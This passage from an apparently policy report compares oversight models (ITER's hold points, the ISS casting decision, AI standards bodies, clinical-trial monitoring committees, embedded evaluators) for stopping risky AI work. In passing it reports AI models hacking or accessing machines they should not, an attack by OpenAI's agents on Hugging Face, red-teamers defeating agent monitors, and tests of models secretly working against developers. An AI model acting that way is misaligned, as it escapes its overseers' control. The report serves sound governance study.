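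A part for ITER may pass through a manufacturer, a domestic agency and an assembly team on three continents, which could easily have created a problem of many hands. The members avoided this by creating an international organisation with legal personality, the ITER Organization. Article 14 of their agreement commits it to France's rules on nuclear safety, licensing, radiation protection and the environment, and a French decree of 2012 authorised it, as the nuclear operator, to create the installation. The organisation specifies, accepts and assembles the parts, and must show that they work. If a part is defective, the regulator writes to the ITER Organization, whoever made the part.

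The regulator, known as ASN until a merger in 2025 and now as ASNR, controls the work partly through hold points, which are stages the operator may not pass without the regulator's agreement. One covered assembly of the tokamak, the ring-shaped machine that will hold the hot gas in which fusion takes place. Engineers have to weld its vacuum vessel together from nine steel sectors. Perrier (2022), writing as ITER's head of safety and quality, explained in *Tokamak assembly hold point* that ITER could not weld the first two sectors until it had satisfied ASN, because the project considered that step irreversible.

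ITER applied in February 2021, and ASN had a year to decide. On 25 January 2022, a week before the deadline, it refused to release the hold point. In ASN's *Demande d'engagement de l'assemblage des équipements du tokamak à l'intérieur du cryostat* (2022), its president told ITER's director-general that:

- ITER had not shown that it could keep workers' exposure to radiation within limits, partly because its radiation maps did not properly account for materials that become radioactive during operation;
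- it had not finished designing the shielding, whose weight affects the structure that supports the machine;
- its model of the building left out recent design changes and known defects, including places where the concrete base had come away from its earthquake supports;
- the first two sectors did not have the right dimensions, so the planned methods of welding and inspecting them might not work.

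These problems were connected because heavier shielding protects workers but adds load to a concrete base that ITER had already poured. ASN, the regulator, had allowed the pouring in 2014 on the understanding that ITER would check the loads before installing the equipment, and it now insisted on that check. It also urged ITER not to make changes to the faulty sectors that would be hard to reverse, and suggested a thorough design review with outside contributions.

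Perrier responded that hold points were a customary part of nuclear regulation and that the decision had not yet affected the schedule. He expected to provide the main answers by the middle of the year. In May 2022 ITER lowered the first sector module into the assembly pit, which it could do because the lift was reversible. Later that year it announced that cooling pipes on the thermal shields were cracking, and it had to take the module out again. World Nuclear News' *Defects found in two key components of ITER's tokamak* quoted the new director-general, Pietro Barabaschi: "We have no other solution but to remove it".

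It is unclear whether the regulator, ASN, saved ITER from welding together parts that it would later have had to cut apart. ASN had objected to the dimensions of the sectors but had not mentioned the cracked pipes in its letter, and Perrier's account suggests that welding was still many months away. The hold point did ensure that the decision to weld would not depend on ITER's desire to keep to its schedule. ASN also criticized how ITER had dealt with the faulty sectors, writing in its report on 2022 that inspections had revealed "a lack of safety culture" in the handling of certain manufacturing deviations.

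More than four years later, the case is still open. ITER repaired the sectors, replaced or repaired the shield panels and adopted a new schedule. The ITER Organization (2026) reports that it had installed six of the nine modules in the pit by 28 July 2026 and expects to position the last in 2027. ASNR's report on 2025 states that ITER needs the regulator's authorisation before it can start assembling the vessel itself, which involves welding the modules together. ITER planned to apply for this in 2026. ASNR also found that ITER had not finished reorganising its safety supervision and was not taking adequate account of the effects of its many technical changes. Because ITER has had difficulty producing a conclusive safety case for the project's whole lifetime, it has proposed to prove the reactor's safety in stages, using what it learns in one phase to justify the next.

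In April 2026, the regulator agreed to exempt ITER's vacuum vessel from rules on pressure equipment because magnetic forces, not coolant pressure, determine the vessel's design, according to the ITER Organization's *Key ruling on ITER vessel strengthens fit-for-purpose fusion regulatory approach* (2026). A regulator that knows the machine well can judge which requirements to enforce and which to drop.

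### The International Space Station and the casting decision

The United States, Russia, Japan, Canada and the European states each supplied parts of the International Space Station, and each partner's space agency looks after its own parts. No partner owns the whole station, and no national regulator inspects it. NASA signed separate memoranda with its partners in 1998, including one with the Russian Space Agency.

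All the partners sit on one Multilateral Coordination Board. The memorandum between NASA and ESA (1998) sets out how the board makes decisions.

The board should reach every decision by consensus. If it cannot do so "within the time required", the chair, who always comes from NASA, may decide. The chair cannot decide issues that are not mainly technical or programmatic, such as political ones, which go only to consultation. A partner that disagrees with a decision can ask for formal consultations and, until they finish, need not carry out the decision on its own parts of the station. NASA therefore cannot use the board to force Russia to operate a Russian module.

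According to ASK Magazine (2013), a NASA publication, NASA has decision-making authority because somebody has to make clear and timely decisions, especially in potential emergencies, and NASA is the biggest contributor. The partners accepted this in return for a say in everything else.

In practice, the Multilateral Coordination Board handles decisions that take time. When Russia wanted to fly a paying visitor, the American businessman Dennis Tito, in April 2001, the other partners raised safety concerns. The board's decision paper (Multilateral Coordination Board, 2001) records a series of meetings from January until the board took up the request on 24 April, four days before Tito flew.

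On 29 July 2021, a few hours after the new Russian laboratory module Nauka docked with the International Space Station, Nauka's thrusters began to fire without a command and turned the whole station. NASA's flight director, Zebulon Scoville, declared an emergency. With only minutes to respond, controllers in Houston and Moscow worked together, and the Russian side fired thrusters on another module and on a docked cargo ship to push the other way. Nobody was hurt, and the controllers regained control after about 45 minutes, by which time the station had turned roughly one and a half times.

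The casting decision could not have resolved this emergency. Scoville later told The New York Times that Nauka could take commands only from a ground station in Russia, which the space station would not pass over for another 70 minutes. Even if NASA had outvoted every partner, it could not have switched the thrusters off. The memorandum did help, because it separates long-range planning by the board from the work of the people who operate the station. The controllers already knew whom to call and which equipment each side ran, so they did not need to convene anyone.

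### What an AI consortium would need to copy them

CERN's method needs a shared site that the partners cannot easily do without. An institute that dislikes the safety rules cannot take its detector elsewhere, because there is only one LHC. The cloud host in the seven-member example also controls the machines, but its customers can rent others. OpenEuroLLM's work runs on four supercomputers, so it has several hosts, none with authority over the whole project. The lack of a common site is one reason some people want to build a joint AI laboratory on CERN's model.

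ITER's method needs a regulator that can refuse permission, and an operator with enough control over the partners' work to answer for it. The EU's AI Act partly meets the need for an operator by placing duties on a model's provider. But the provider does not need the European Commission's permission to begin training or to release a model, so the Act has no equivalent of the hold point. Publishing a model for anyone to download is like welding in that it cannot be undone, because the developer cannot recall the copies. A consortium could set its own hold point before publication, but its members could vote to remove it, whereas ITER's members cannot remove one set by the French regulator.

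The space station's method needs a dominant partner that the others trust with the final decision. A consortium in which every member has one vote lacks such a partner. In a testing partnership, the developer is often dominant, but its own model is under test, and a bad result could delay the launch. NASA also had an interest in the station's schedule, but its partners could refuse to act on their own modules. An evaluator that disagrees with a developer can stop testing, but that does not prevent the developer from releasing the model.

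The casting decision is the easiest of the three methods to copy, because the members can create it by contract and need not give it to the richest partner. The seven members could agree that if they do not reach consensus within 15 minutes, the evaluator decides whether a test continues. They would also have to give the evaluator a way to shut the model down, and check that it works before the test begins. Otherwise, the engineer could have the authority to stop the test but no means of doing so until the second developer's staff return on Monday.

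## What oversight bodies have AI collaborations set up, and what can they do?

The seven members might look for an existing body to make the casting decision instead of giving it to one of themselves. Companies, governments and researchers have created many boards, forums and networks to oversee AI or set standards for it. Nearly all can give advice, and some can see information that developers keep from the public. Hardly any can block a release or stop a test, and the most ambitious one is still being planned.

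### Open collaborations and the AI Alliance

BigScience had an ethical charter and released BLOOM under a licence that forbids a list of harmful uses. In principle, the licence gave the project some control over the model after release, but BigScience had no legal entity and so could not sue anyone who broke the terms.

BigCode, a related project that Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow started in 2022, trained models to write computer code. It published a "governance card" explaining how it made decisions, and it let programmers have their own code removed from the training data. Most of the larger bodies give outsiders no such power. The power was limited, however, because removing code from a dataset does not change models already trained on it.

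The AI Alliance has more elaborate rules. Its two boards handle money and legal matters, and they or their delegates approve most projects' entry or exit. A steering committee advises on strategy and monitors all projects' progress, but it must leave daily decisions to each project's leaders.

The boards' powers depend on who runs a project. The AI Alliance runs "managed" projects itself, so its boards could presumably close one. A member organisation runs each "supported" project, and the alliance can only withdraw its help or seek a remedy if the member breaks the rules. The alliance says it wants "the simplest, lowest friction remedy possible". "Member" projects remain entirely under the member's control.

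Most of the rules concern openness. A project must name its leaders, disclose where its code, data and money come from, and publish its results under an open licence. If somebody identifies a concern about safe use, a board or its delegate may allow a managed project to depart from the standard licence. The boards can therefore influence the release terms of a worrying model, but only if someone raises the concern with them.

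### Forums, consortia and networks

The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit funded by its member companies and governed by a board of their representatives. It publishes guidance on safety practices and gives members a channel for sharing information about threats. It hardly fits Bovens's definition of an accountability forum, because the people who would question the companies work for them.

The NIST consortium is much larger, with over 290 organisations by March 2026. MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members* reports that its members range from state and local governments to Microsoft, Google and OpenAI. When NIST renamed the consortium in May 2026, it invited any organisation with relevant technical skills to apply and said it would select participants first come, first served. This method suits a research group better than an oversight body. The consortium's six groups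 write draft standards, documentation templates and test methods, and one of its aims is now to promote the use of American AI. The public statement that NIST allows members to make includes the sentence "NIST does not evaluate commercial products under this Consortium".

Another part of NIST, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), does test companies' models. CAISI, which was called the American AI Safety Institute until 2025, has memoranda of understanding with leading developers. According to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), these give it access to models before and after deployment and waive the usual terms of service so that testers can try to break the safeguards. CAISI shares its results with the developers in confidence. It may therefore be the first body outside a company to learn that a model is dangerous, but under these memoranda it would have to rely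 on the company to act.

Governments also test models together. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, it dropped "safety" from its name and the United Kingdom became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

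The network's work is technical. In one exercise, Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led tests of how well models follow safety rules in different languages. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) lists nine of the ten members as participants, all but the United States, so members evidently need not join every exercise. In July 2026 the network published advice on best practice for third-party evaluators. Britain's AI Security Institute then published an account of a meeting in Seoul where members discussed the science of testing with companies and civil society groups (UK AISI, 2026).

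A common method would help when a consortium's evaluator and developer disagree about what a test result means. But the network has no authority over developers, and its members represent their governments. NIST stated in February 2026 that CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. The network is therefore a poor choice of neutral referee between, for example, an American developer and a European university.

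Independent evaluators formed the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025. An evaluator that negotiates alone has little bargaining power, because the developer can find another one. If evaluators all insist on the same minimum terms, a developer will have more trouble finding one that offers an easier test. However, the forum cannot require developers to be tested.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's preferred term for AI. The document is 308 words long. It describes four "layers of controls and audits" for each company:

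1. The company monitors its models during training and deployment for dangerous abilities, such as those useful for cyberattacks or for biological and chemical weapons.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

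The first layer covers the Friday evening in the example almost exactly. It requires a company to ensure that its models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). If the first developer had signed the accord, the login to the strange machine would break that commitment. However, this would give the engineer little help, because the four layers set no deadline for acting on a problem and do not require anyone to tell the machine's owner.

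The Accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", but no court will enforce it. Business Standard's *US AI accord* says it doesn't create a common auditor or specify a testing method, so each company can choose an auditor and agree with it on what to test. The four layers also contain no promise to publish the auditor's findings. An auditor that a company selects, pays and can replace may still do honest work, as financial auditors mostly do, but AI auditors largely lack the professional standards and legal duties that financial auditors have.

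The board committee is potentially the most powerful body in the Accord, because directors can give orders to executives. A determined committee could postpone a release or stop a training run. But the directors have duties to shareholders, who may lose money from a delay, and the Accord does not require the committee to explain its decisions to anyone outside the company.

Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83*, a newsletter from an American research and advocacy group, judged that the commitments did not go much further than existing ones, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised to give embedded outside evaluators employee-like access. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a blog post hostile to the large developers, criticized the Accord for asking less than any of the signatories had publicly demanded. The Accord does, however, extend the idea of an outside audit to Meta, Nvidia and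 xAI.

In October, the US government's new AI task force asked developers to report and resolve security incidents or face unspecified consequences, according to News India Times' *Tycoons Amplify Calls For Stronger AI Rules As Risks Mount* (2026).

### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American organisation that would test the most powerful AI systems before their release. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers. He left open whether it should be a partnership between government and industry or an industry-run body, according to the Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo's *গুগল, ওপেনএআই ও অ্যানথ্রপিকের যৌথ এআই নিরাপত্তা সংস্থা গঠনের উদ্যোগ*.

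Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had been holding working group meetings since July about setting up an AI safety standards body, according to a September report from the Hong Kong financial news service etnet, *【ＡＩ】Anthropic、OpenAI及Google擬合作成立AI產業安全標準機構* (2026). The body is tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The companies first wanted the federal government to have a role, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration, so they decided to go ahead without government oversight.

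The fullest public account of what it would do is 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese-language summary of reporting by The Information, an American technology publication. The authority would:

- support third-party testing of models before deployment;
- set rules for how developers report safety and security incidents;
- specify what it takes to keep the safety promises that developers have already made;
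- certify independent auditors.

The founders have not settled whether the authority would test models itself. Some members of the working group think CAISI lacks the resources for the job and want to add their own tests, but they have not agreed how to divide the work. The authority would also decide which models are advanced enough to need evaluation. Meta and many developers of open models are not expected to be in the first round.

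The working group has discussed possible leaders, though it may not have approached all of them. The names include Arati Prabhakar, a science adviser to President Biden, and Sriram Krishnan, an AI adviser to President Trump. Candidates for scientific adviser include Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Both know the subject very well, but Barnes would help certify auditors in the field where METR works, and Christiano would help set standards for OpenAI. The authority would need rules on when its advisers must step aside.

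The comparison with FINRA makes the planned authority look stronger than it is. FINRA is a private body funded by the brokerage industry, but American law requires most firms that sell securities to the public to join it, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves its rules. FINRA can fine brokers and bar them from the industry. A firm that FINRA expels generally loses its business, whereas a developer that left the new authority could keep releasing models. Stan (2026) reported in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the founders had not set out any enforcement powers.

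Without an announcement from the founders, the authority's launch is unconfirmed. Some news aggregators reported in October 2026 that it had launched, but the original report, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, described a plan with a target of the end of the year or early 2027. On 15 September, OpenAI had confirmed only that it was working with Google and Anthropic on the idea. It is therefore too early for a consortium to write the authority into its contracts.

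### Who can do what

The table compares the powers of these bodies. "Publish" means publishing a finding about a member or developer without its consent, and "stop work" means halting a test or training run that belongs to someone else.

| Body | Who funds and appoints it | Advise | See internal information | Publish | Block a release | Stop work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigScience and BigCode | Host companies, public computing time and volunteers; run by participants | Yes | Yes, as participants | Mostly open work | No separate body | No separate body |
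| AI Alliance boards | Members and sponsors | Yes | Yes, but nothing confidential | Mostly open work | Managed projects only | Managed projects only |
| Frontier Model Forum | Member companies, which fill its board | Yes | What members share | No | No | No |
| NIST consortium | US government; NIST selects members | Yes | What members contribute | Members need clearance from NIST | No | No |
| CAISI | US government | Yes | Yes, under its memoranda | Shares results in confidence | No | No |
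| International Network | Governments, each of which sends its own institute | Yes | What members share | No | No | No |
| AI Evaluator Forum | Formed by evaluators | Yes | Depends on each evaluator's contract | Depends on each contract | No | No |
| External auditor under the Accord | The company it audits | Yes | Yes | Not promised | No | No |
| Board committee under the Accord | The company | Yes | Yes | Not promised | Through the board | Through the board |
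| Standards Authority (planned) | Mostly industry; three developers are choosing its leaders | Yes | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |

The AI Alliance's boards have power over the projects that the alliance runs itself. Elsewhere, only a company's own directors can stop anything. The outside bodies with the best access, CAISI and the auditors, have to persuade the company to act. They would have some leverage if they were allowed to publish their warnings, because a developer that ignored one would have to defend its decision to customers, journalists and legislators.

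Australia plans a regulator with stronger powers. On 10 November 2026 its government announced that it would legislate to require frontier AI companies to allow independent evaluation, report incidents rapidly and keep security controls, with "significant penalties" for failing to comply. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's commentary, cautions that there is no draft legislation, start date or definition of which companies the law would cover.

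### The charge of a cartel

In September 2026, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agreed that AI needs guardrails but questioned "who writes them, who gets to participate and whose interests the rules are protecting" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026).

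Large companies can afford safety teams and outside audits far more easily than small ones. If three of them base the standards on what they already do, they will comply from the first day, while their competitors will still need to hire people to meet the rules. AI Central reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has described the developers' safety campaign as a way to build a "moat" against competitors. Developers of open models worry in particular that, although the first round of evaluations may not cover them, a standard written without them could apply to them later.

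Hassabis had a practical reason to involve the industry, since large-scale testing needs talented staff and a great deal of computing power, and he expected most of the money to come from the companies. The founders can also say in their defence that they asked for federal oversight first. But established companies often welcome regulation that burdens newcomers more than themselves, which weakens this defence.

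However, companies can fund an oversight body without controlling it. FINRA gets its money from the industry it oversees, but a government agency must still approve its rules. The Standards Authority could become somewhat more independent by reserving seats for smaller developers, universities and the public, publishing its drafts for comment, and setting thresholds based on what a model can do instead of who made it. Gomez's suspicion will seem much more reasonable if the three founders refuse all of these measures.

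### Should each company answer for itself?

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang both publicly opposed a new regulator run jointly by government and industry. They then signed the Accord, which starts from the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Zuckerberg welcomed it as a significant positive step.

A good argument for this principle is that if each company answers for its own models, none can shift the blame to a committee. Thompson's warnings about shared blame support this argument. A new authority could even make matters worse if developers relied on its approval instead of their own judgement.

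The principle works best when one company builds, tests and deploys a model by itself. In the seven-member example, the model might still have reached the strange machine even if every member had looked after its own technology, because the fault lay in how the parts worked together. If no outside body is responsible for how the parts work together, the members have to assign that responsibility among themselves.

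### Can competitors agree to pause?

Competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to limit what they sell, and a joint decision to delay new models looks like such an agreement. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants companies to cooperate on slowing development, but he has acknowledged that this could breach antitrust law and said that the US government would "need to issue a narrow waiver". According to the Center for AI Safety, a lawsuit already accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of illegally agreeing to reduce the quality of their products and improve them more slowly.

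The AI Alliance deals with the risk by avoiding such agreements. It tells project leaders to remind participants at formal meetings that competitors must not discuss joint action that restrains competition, and that taking part does not restrict anyone's use or sale of any technology. This protects members, but it also means they could not use the alliance to agree to hold back a dangerous model.

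The Accord says the companies "will meet regularly to establish standards and best practices". The Center for AI Safety suggests that this sentence might work as the waiver Amodei wanted, in which case it could be the most important part of the document. That seems optimistic, because a president's signature on a voluntary statement does not change the antitrust statutes and would not stop a private plaintiff from suing. At most, it might make federal officials less inclined to object to the meetings.

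The risk under competition law depends heavily on what the companies agree to do. A shared test for hacking ability should be easier to defend than an agreement not to release any models before March, because each company can still decide how to respond to the results. A company may also pause on its own. A clause that lets an evaluator stop a joint test carries still less risk, because it governs work the members do together and leaves them free to compete elsewhere. The members should have a competition lawyer review the clause in advance, since they may not be able to reach one in an emergency.

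### Do new bodies stand in for action?

One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by creating another organisation, whether or not it solves the problem. Some evidence supports this. Three of the forum's four founders are now planning a second body with overlapping aims. The NIST consortium started work in January 2024, and in July 2026 NIST expected the consortium's activities to "resume in earnest" in August. The consortium and the international network have both removed "safety" from their names.

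David Robinson, who recently resigned as a leader of OpenAI's safety team, said of the Accord, "This is no substitute for hard law" (Los Angeles Times, *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls*, 2026). He observed that only weeks now pass between model generations. A body that takes a year to choose its chief executive could miss several generations.

The reply is that legislators cannot sensibly require an audit until people agree on what auditors should check and who is qualified to do it, and voluntary bodies can work that out while parliaments argue. The Accord acknowledges that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Gupta reported in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* that Amodei went further on 30 November 2026, calling for government-approved testing and third-party audits that could block the deployment of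 unsafe systems.

Both sides could be right about different bodies, so it makes sense to judge each body by whether its findings have ever led a developer to delay, change or cancel something. A standards group may meet this criterion indirectly if an evaluator later uses its test to show that a model is unsafe. The Standards Authority has not opened yet, so it has no record to judge. Its founders could weaken the charge by stating, before it opens, what happens to a member that releases a model after failing a test.

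## What gives an oversight body the power to stop work?

Most bodies that oversee AI can only advise, but advice can be enough to stop work. The committees that monitor trials of new drugs usually can't order anyone to stop either, yet sponsors still end trials on their advice. Their influence comes from the information they can see and from who else hears their recommendations.

### Data monitoring committees

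A data monitoring committee is an independent group that reviews the accumulating results of a clinical trial and advises whether it should continue. The trial's sponsor, often a drug company, appoints it. In its 2006 guidance, *Establishment and Operation of Clinical Trial Data Monitoring Committees*, the US Food and Drug Administration expects the committee to include doctors who know the disease, at least one statistician and sometimes an ethicist. Members should have no serious financial interest in the outcome and no part in running the trial.

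In a blinded drug trial, patients and their doctors do not know who is taking the drug and who is taking a placebo, but the data monitoring committee can know. A statistician outside the trial team prepares reports that compare the two groups, and the committee discusses them in a closed session without the sponsor. The secrecy stops early results from influencing how doctors treat or recruit patients. It also means the committee knows more than the drug's maker about whether the drug is hurting people. In AI, by contrast, the developer normally knows far more about its model than any evaluator does.

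The sponsor and the committee agree on a charter before the committee sees any results. The charter sets out who the members are, when they meet, which reports they receive, how they vote, what statistical guidelines they use and who receives their recommendations. The committee can then recommend that the trial continue, change, pause or end.

The sponsor usually decides whether to stop a trial. But a sponsor that ignored the committee's safety warning would have to justify itself to ethics committees, which can suspend their approval, and to a regulator, which can halt the trial. Much like the audit offices Bovens describes, the committee that gave the warning therefore relies on other bodies with the power to act on it.

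The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial shows that such a committee can notice harm that a doctor with a handful of patients could hardly have seen. Doctors gave encainide and flecainide to heart attack survivors because the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats that often precede sudden death. In 1989 the trial stopped both drugs on its monitoring board's advice. *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt, Liebson and colleagues, 1991) reported that 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo.

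### When should a bad result stop the work?

A committee that looks at the data often enough will eventually see something alarming by chance. Statisticians commonly call a difference between two groups significant if a difference at least that large would occur less than 5% of the time when the drug has no effect. This gives a 5% chance of a false alarm if the committee looks once. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe (1969), in *Repeated Significance Tests on Accumulating Data*, calculated what happens if it looks more often. With five equally spaced looks, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to about 14%. (Five separate trials would give 1 − 0.95^5, or 23%. The figure here is lower because each look includes the data from the earlier ones.)

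O'Brien and Fleming (1979), in *A Multiple Testing Procedure for Clinical Trials*, proposed a boundary that is very strict at first and relaxes as data accumulate. Let Z be the difference between the groups divided by its standard error, which measures how much the difference would vary by chance. A single look at the 5% level requires Z to be at least 1.96 in either direction. With five looks, the O'Brien–Fleming boundary at look k is

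Z ≥ 2.04 × √(5/k), again in either direction.

| Look | Z needed to stop | Equivalent significance level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.56 | 0.0005% |
| 2 | 3.23 | 0.13% |
| 3 | 2.63 | 0.8% |
| 4 | 2.28 | 2.3% |
| 5 | 2.04 | 4.1% |

The chance of a false alarm across all five looks is then 5%. Committees treat such boundaries as guidelines, and many use a looser one for harm than for benefit, since they need less proof to protect patients than to declare that a drug works. They can also act on a single event, as AstraZeneca did when it paused its COVID-19 vaccine trial in 2020.

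Developers test successive versions of a model during training, and each test is another chance for a false result. An evaluator that raises the alarm at the first unusual score will raise many false alarms, and colleagues will learn to ignore it. Passing a dangerous model is probably a worse error. Suppose a dangerous model passes a certain test 30% of the time. If the developer may run the test three times and report the best result, the model's chance of passing rises to 1 − 0.7^3, or about 66%. The partners should therefore decide before testing how many attempts count and what score requires them to stop work.

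The O'Brien–Fleming boundary transfers less well to AI tests. It requires overwhelming evidence to stop a trial at the first look, which is sensible when stopping early would leave doctors unsure whether a useful drug works. Pausing an AI test early loses little, and continuing it may do serious harm. Training also changes the model, whereas a drug stays the same throughout a trial, so last month's results may not apply to this month's version. Test scores may also be a poor guide to behaviour elsewhere. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people might lose control of AI, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to learn much from such results beyond the specific settings of the test.

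The members can agree in advance that a single login by a model to an unlisted machine is enough to act on, so the engineer who sees it doesn't need a significance test.

### What a body needs besides good judgement

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and interrupt the work while doing so can still change the outcome. Those people must also answer for failing to act. Under this definition, warning, auditing and publishing do not amount to control. A data monitoring committee therefore does not have control by itself, but it does together with the ethics committees and the regulator.

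An oversight body needs the authority to stop work, preferably for a short list of specific actions. Rosenbacke and colleagues want a supervisor inside each large AI laboratory who could halt training runs above a stated amount of computing power, the release of models above a stated level of capability, and the use of agents outside a sandbox (a closed test environment). Lesser concerns would go first to a named senior person, then to the laboratory's board, and finally to an independent body, with a time limit at each step.

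A contract could give an oversight body the power to stop work without a new law. The paper acknowledges that a laboratory could withdraw from the contract if told to stop work worth years of effort, so it calls for legislation to follow. A consortium can reduce this risk for short stops by requiring notice. If the notice period is 30 days, a member that resigns after a stop is ordered remains bound by the contract for another 30 days.

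Companies have set up boards without settling whether the boards' decisions are binding. *How to Design an AI Ethics Board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) treats this as one of the main design choices, along with the board's responsibilities, legal structure, membership and resources. Members of a board that only advises can embarrass the company by resigning, but they can do so only once. In 2022 the ethics board of Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, voted against even a limited police trial of drones carrying Tasers. The company then announced a plan to develop such drones for schools, and nine members of the board resigned. Axon suspended the plan within days of announcing it, amid public criticism.

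The authority to stop work is of little use to an oversight body that doesn't know when something is wrong. In the seven-member example, the evaluator sees every command, so it is well placed to raise an alarm, while the public funder, which reads a quarterly report, is not. If a board relies on the developer to report problems, the developer largely controls when the board can use its power.

Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that a bank cannot stop paying its supervisor after a disagreement, and they propose that laboratories pay evaluators through a pooled fund run by an independent body. Sponsors generally pay the members of data monitoring committees, but this is less worrying because the members usually have other jobs and the fees are a small part of their income. A specialist evaluator may depend on a few developers for most of its work. In the example, the funder could pay the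 evaluator directly from the grant, so that the first developer could not withhold the fee.

The body also needs enough time to check the work before the next step makes the check irrelevant. The same paper proposes that laboratories publish how long each new generation of models took to build and how long an independent team took to review it. Neither number measures safety, since a long review can still be poor. But if a laboratory starts training the next model before anyone has resolved serious questions about the last one, it accumulates what the paper calls "review debt".

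Finally, the person who objects needs protection. On a Toyota assembly line, any worker can pull a cord to stop production, and nobody may punish them for it. People at AI companies have reason to wonder whether they would be protected in the same way. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what a spokesperson said were breaches of its rules on sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they had lost their jobs over how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed Balesni's claim that colleagues were now afraid to speak up. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, but in either case the dismissals may make employees hesitate to talk to evaluators. The clause that lets the evaluator's engineer stop a test should therefore not only protect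 her employer from its partners but also forbid the employer to discipline her for a stop made in good faith.

An oversight body can have the power to stop work and still fail to use it. The Swiss financial regulator FINMA had broad powers over the bank Credit Suisse and used many of them, but never the strongest, before the bank collapsed in 2023. Rosenbacke and colleagues regard a stop authority as unproven until someone has used or tested it. Three of the four work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have a stake in the subject, and they admit that none of the theories they draw on proves their measures would work. Their demand for a test is still easy to defend, because a consortium can check in an afternoon whether an engineer's command shuts the model down.

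### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer, usually in its offices, with access to its systems, staff and documents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) traces the practice to March 2026, when one person from METR spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. The exercise found several previously unknown weaknesses. That summer, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. They could not query the model involved and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

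Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators work continuously, have the same access as employees who do similar safety work, and publish a detailed report at least every three months. The developer could remove sensitive information, but not findings it disliked, and serious unresolved concerns would go to its board of directors. Charnock and colleagues expect the worst of these concerns to reach a government body eventually. The proposal is a good way to inform people who can stop work, but it leaves the decision to stop with them.

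Anthropic and OpenAI promised employee-like access in September 2026. Anthropic's Dario Amodei added that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control".

Anthropic chose Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. It will pay Faculty directly, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess. Anthropic was also discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own money, which would better meet this objection.

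Evaluators' right to publish was negotiable. As late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two unnamed people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before control their conclusions and what they publish. For new firms, it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports. OpenAI said that it does not seek to approve a report's full text, but that it redacts confidential information and lets evaluators disclose major redactions.

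On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, it presented them as supporting its commitments under the White House Accord. Their work differs a good deal:

- Apollo Research is to assess whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI would detect it.
- METR is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.
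- Transluce is to spend six weeks checking the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests, which examine whether models do what people intend.
- Goodfire is to analyse what happens inside models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

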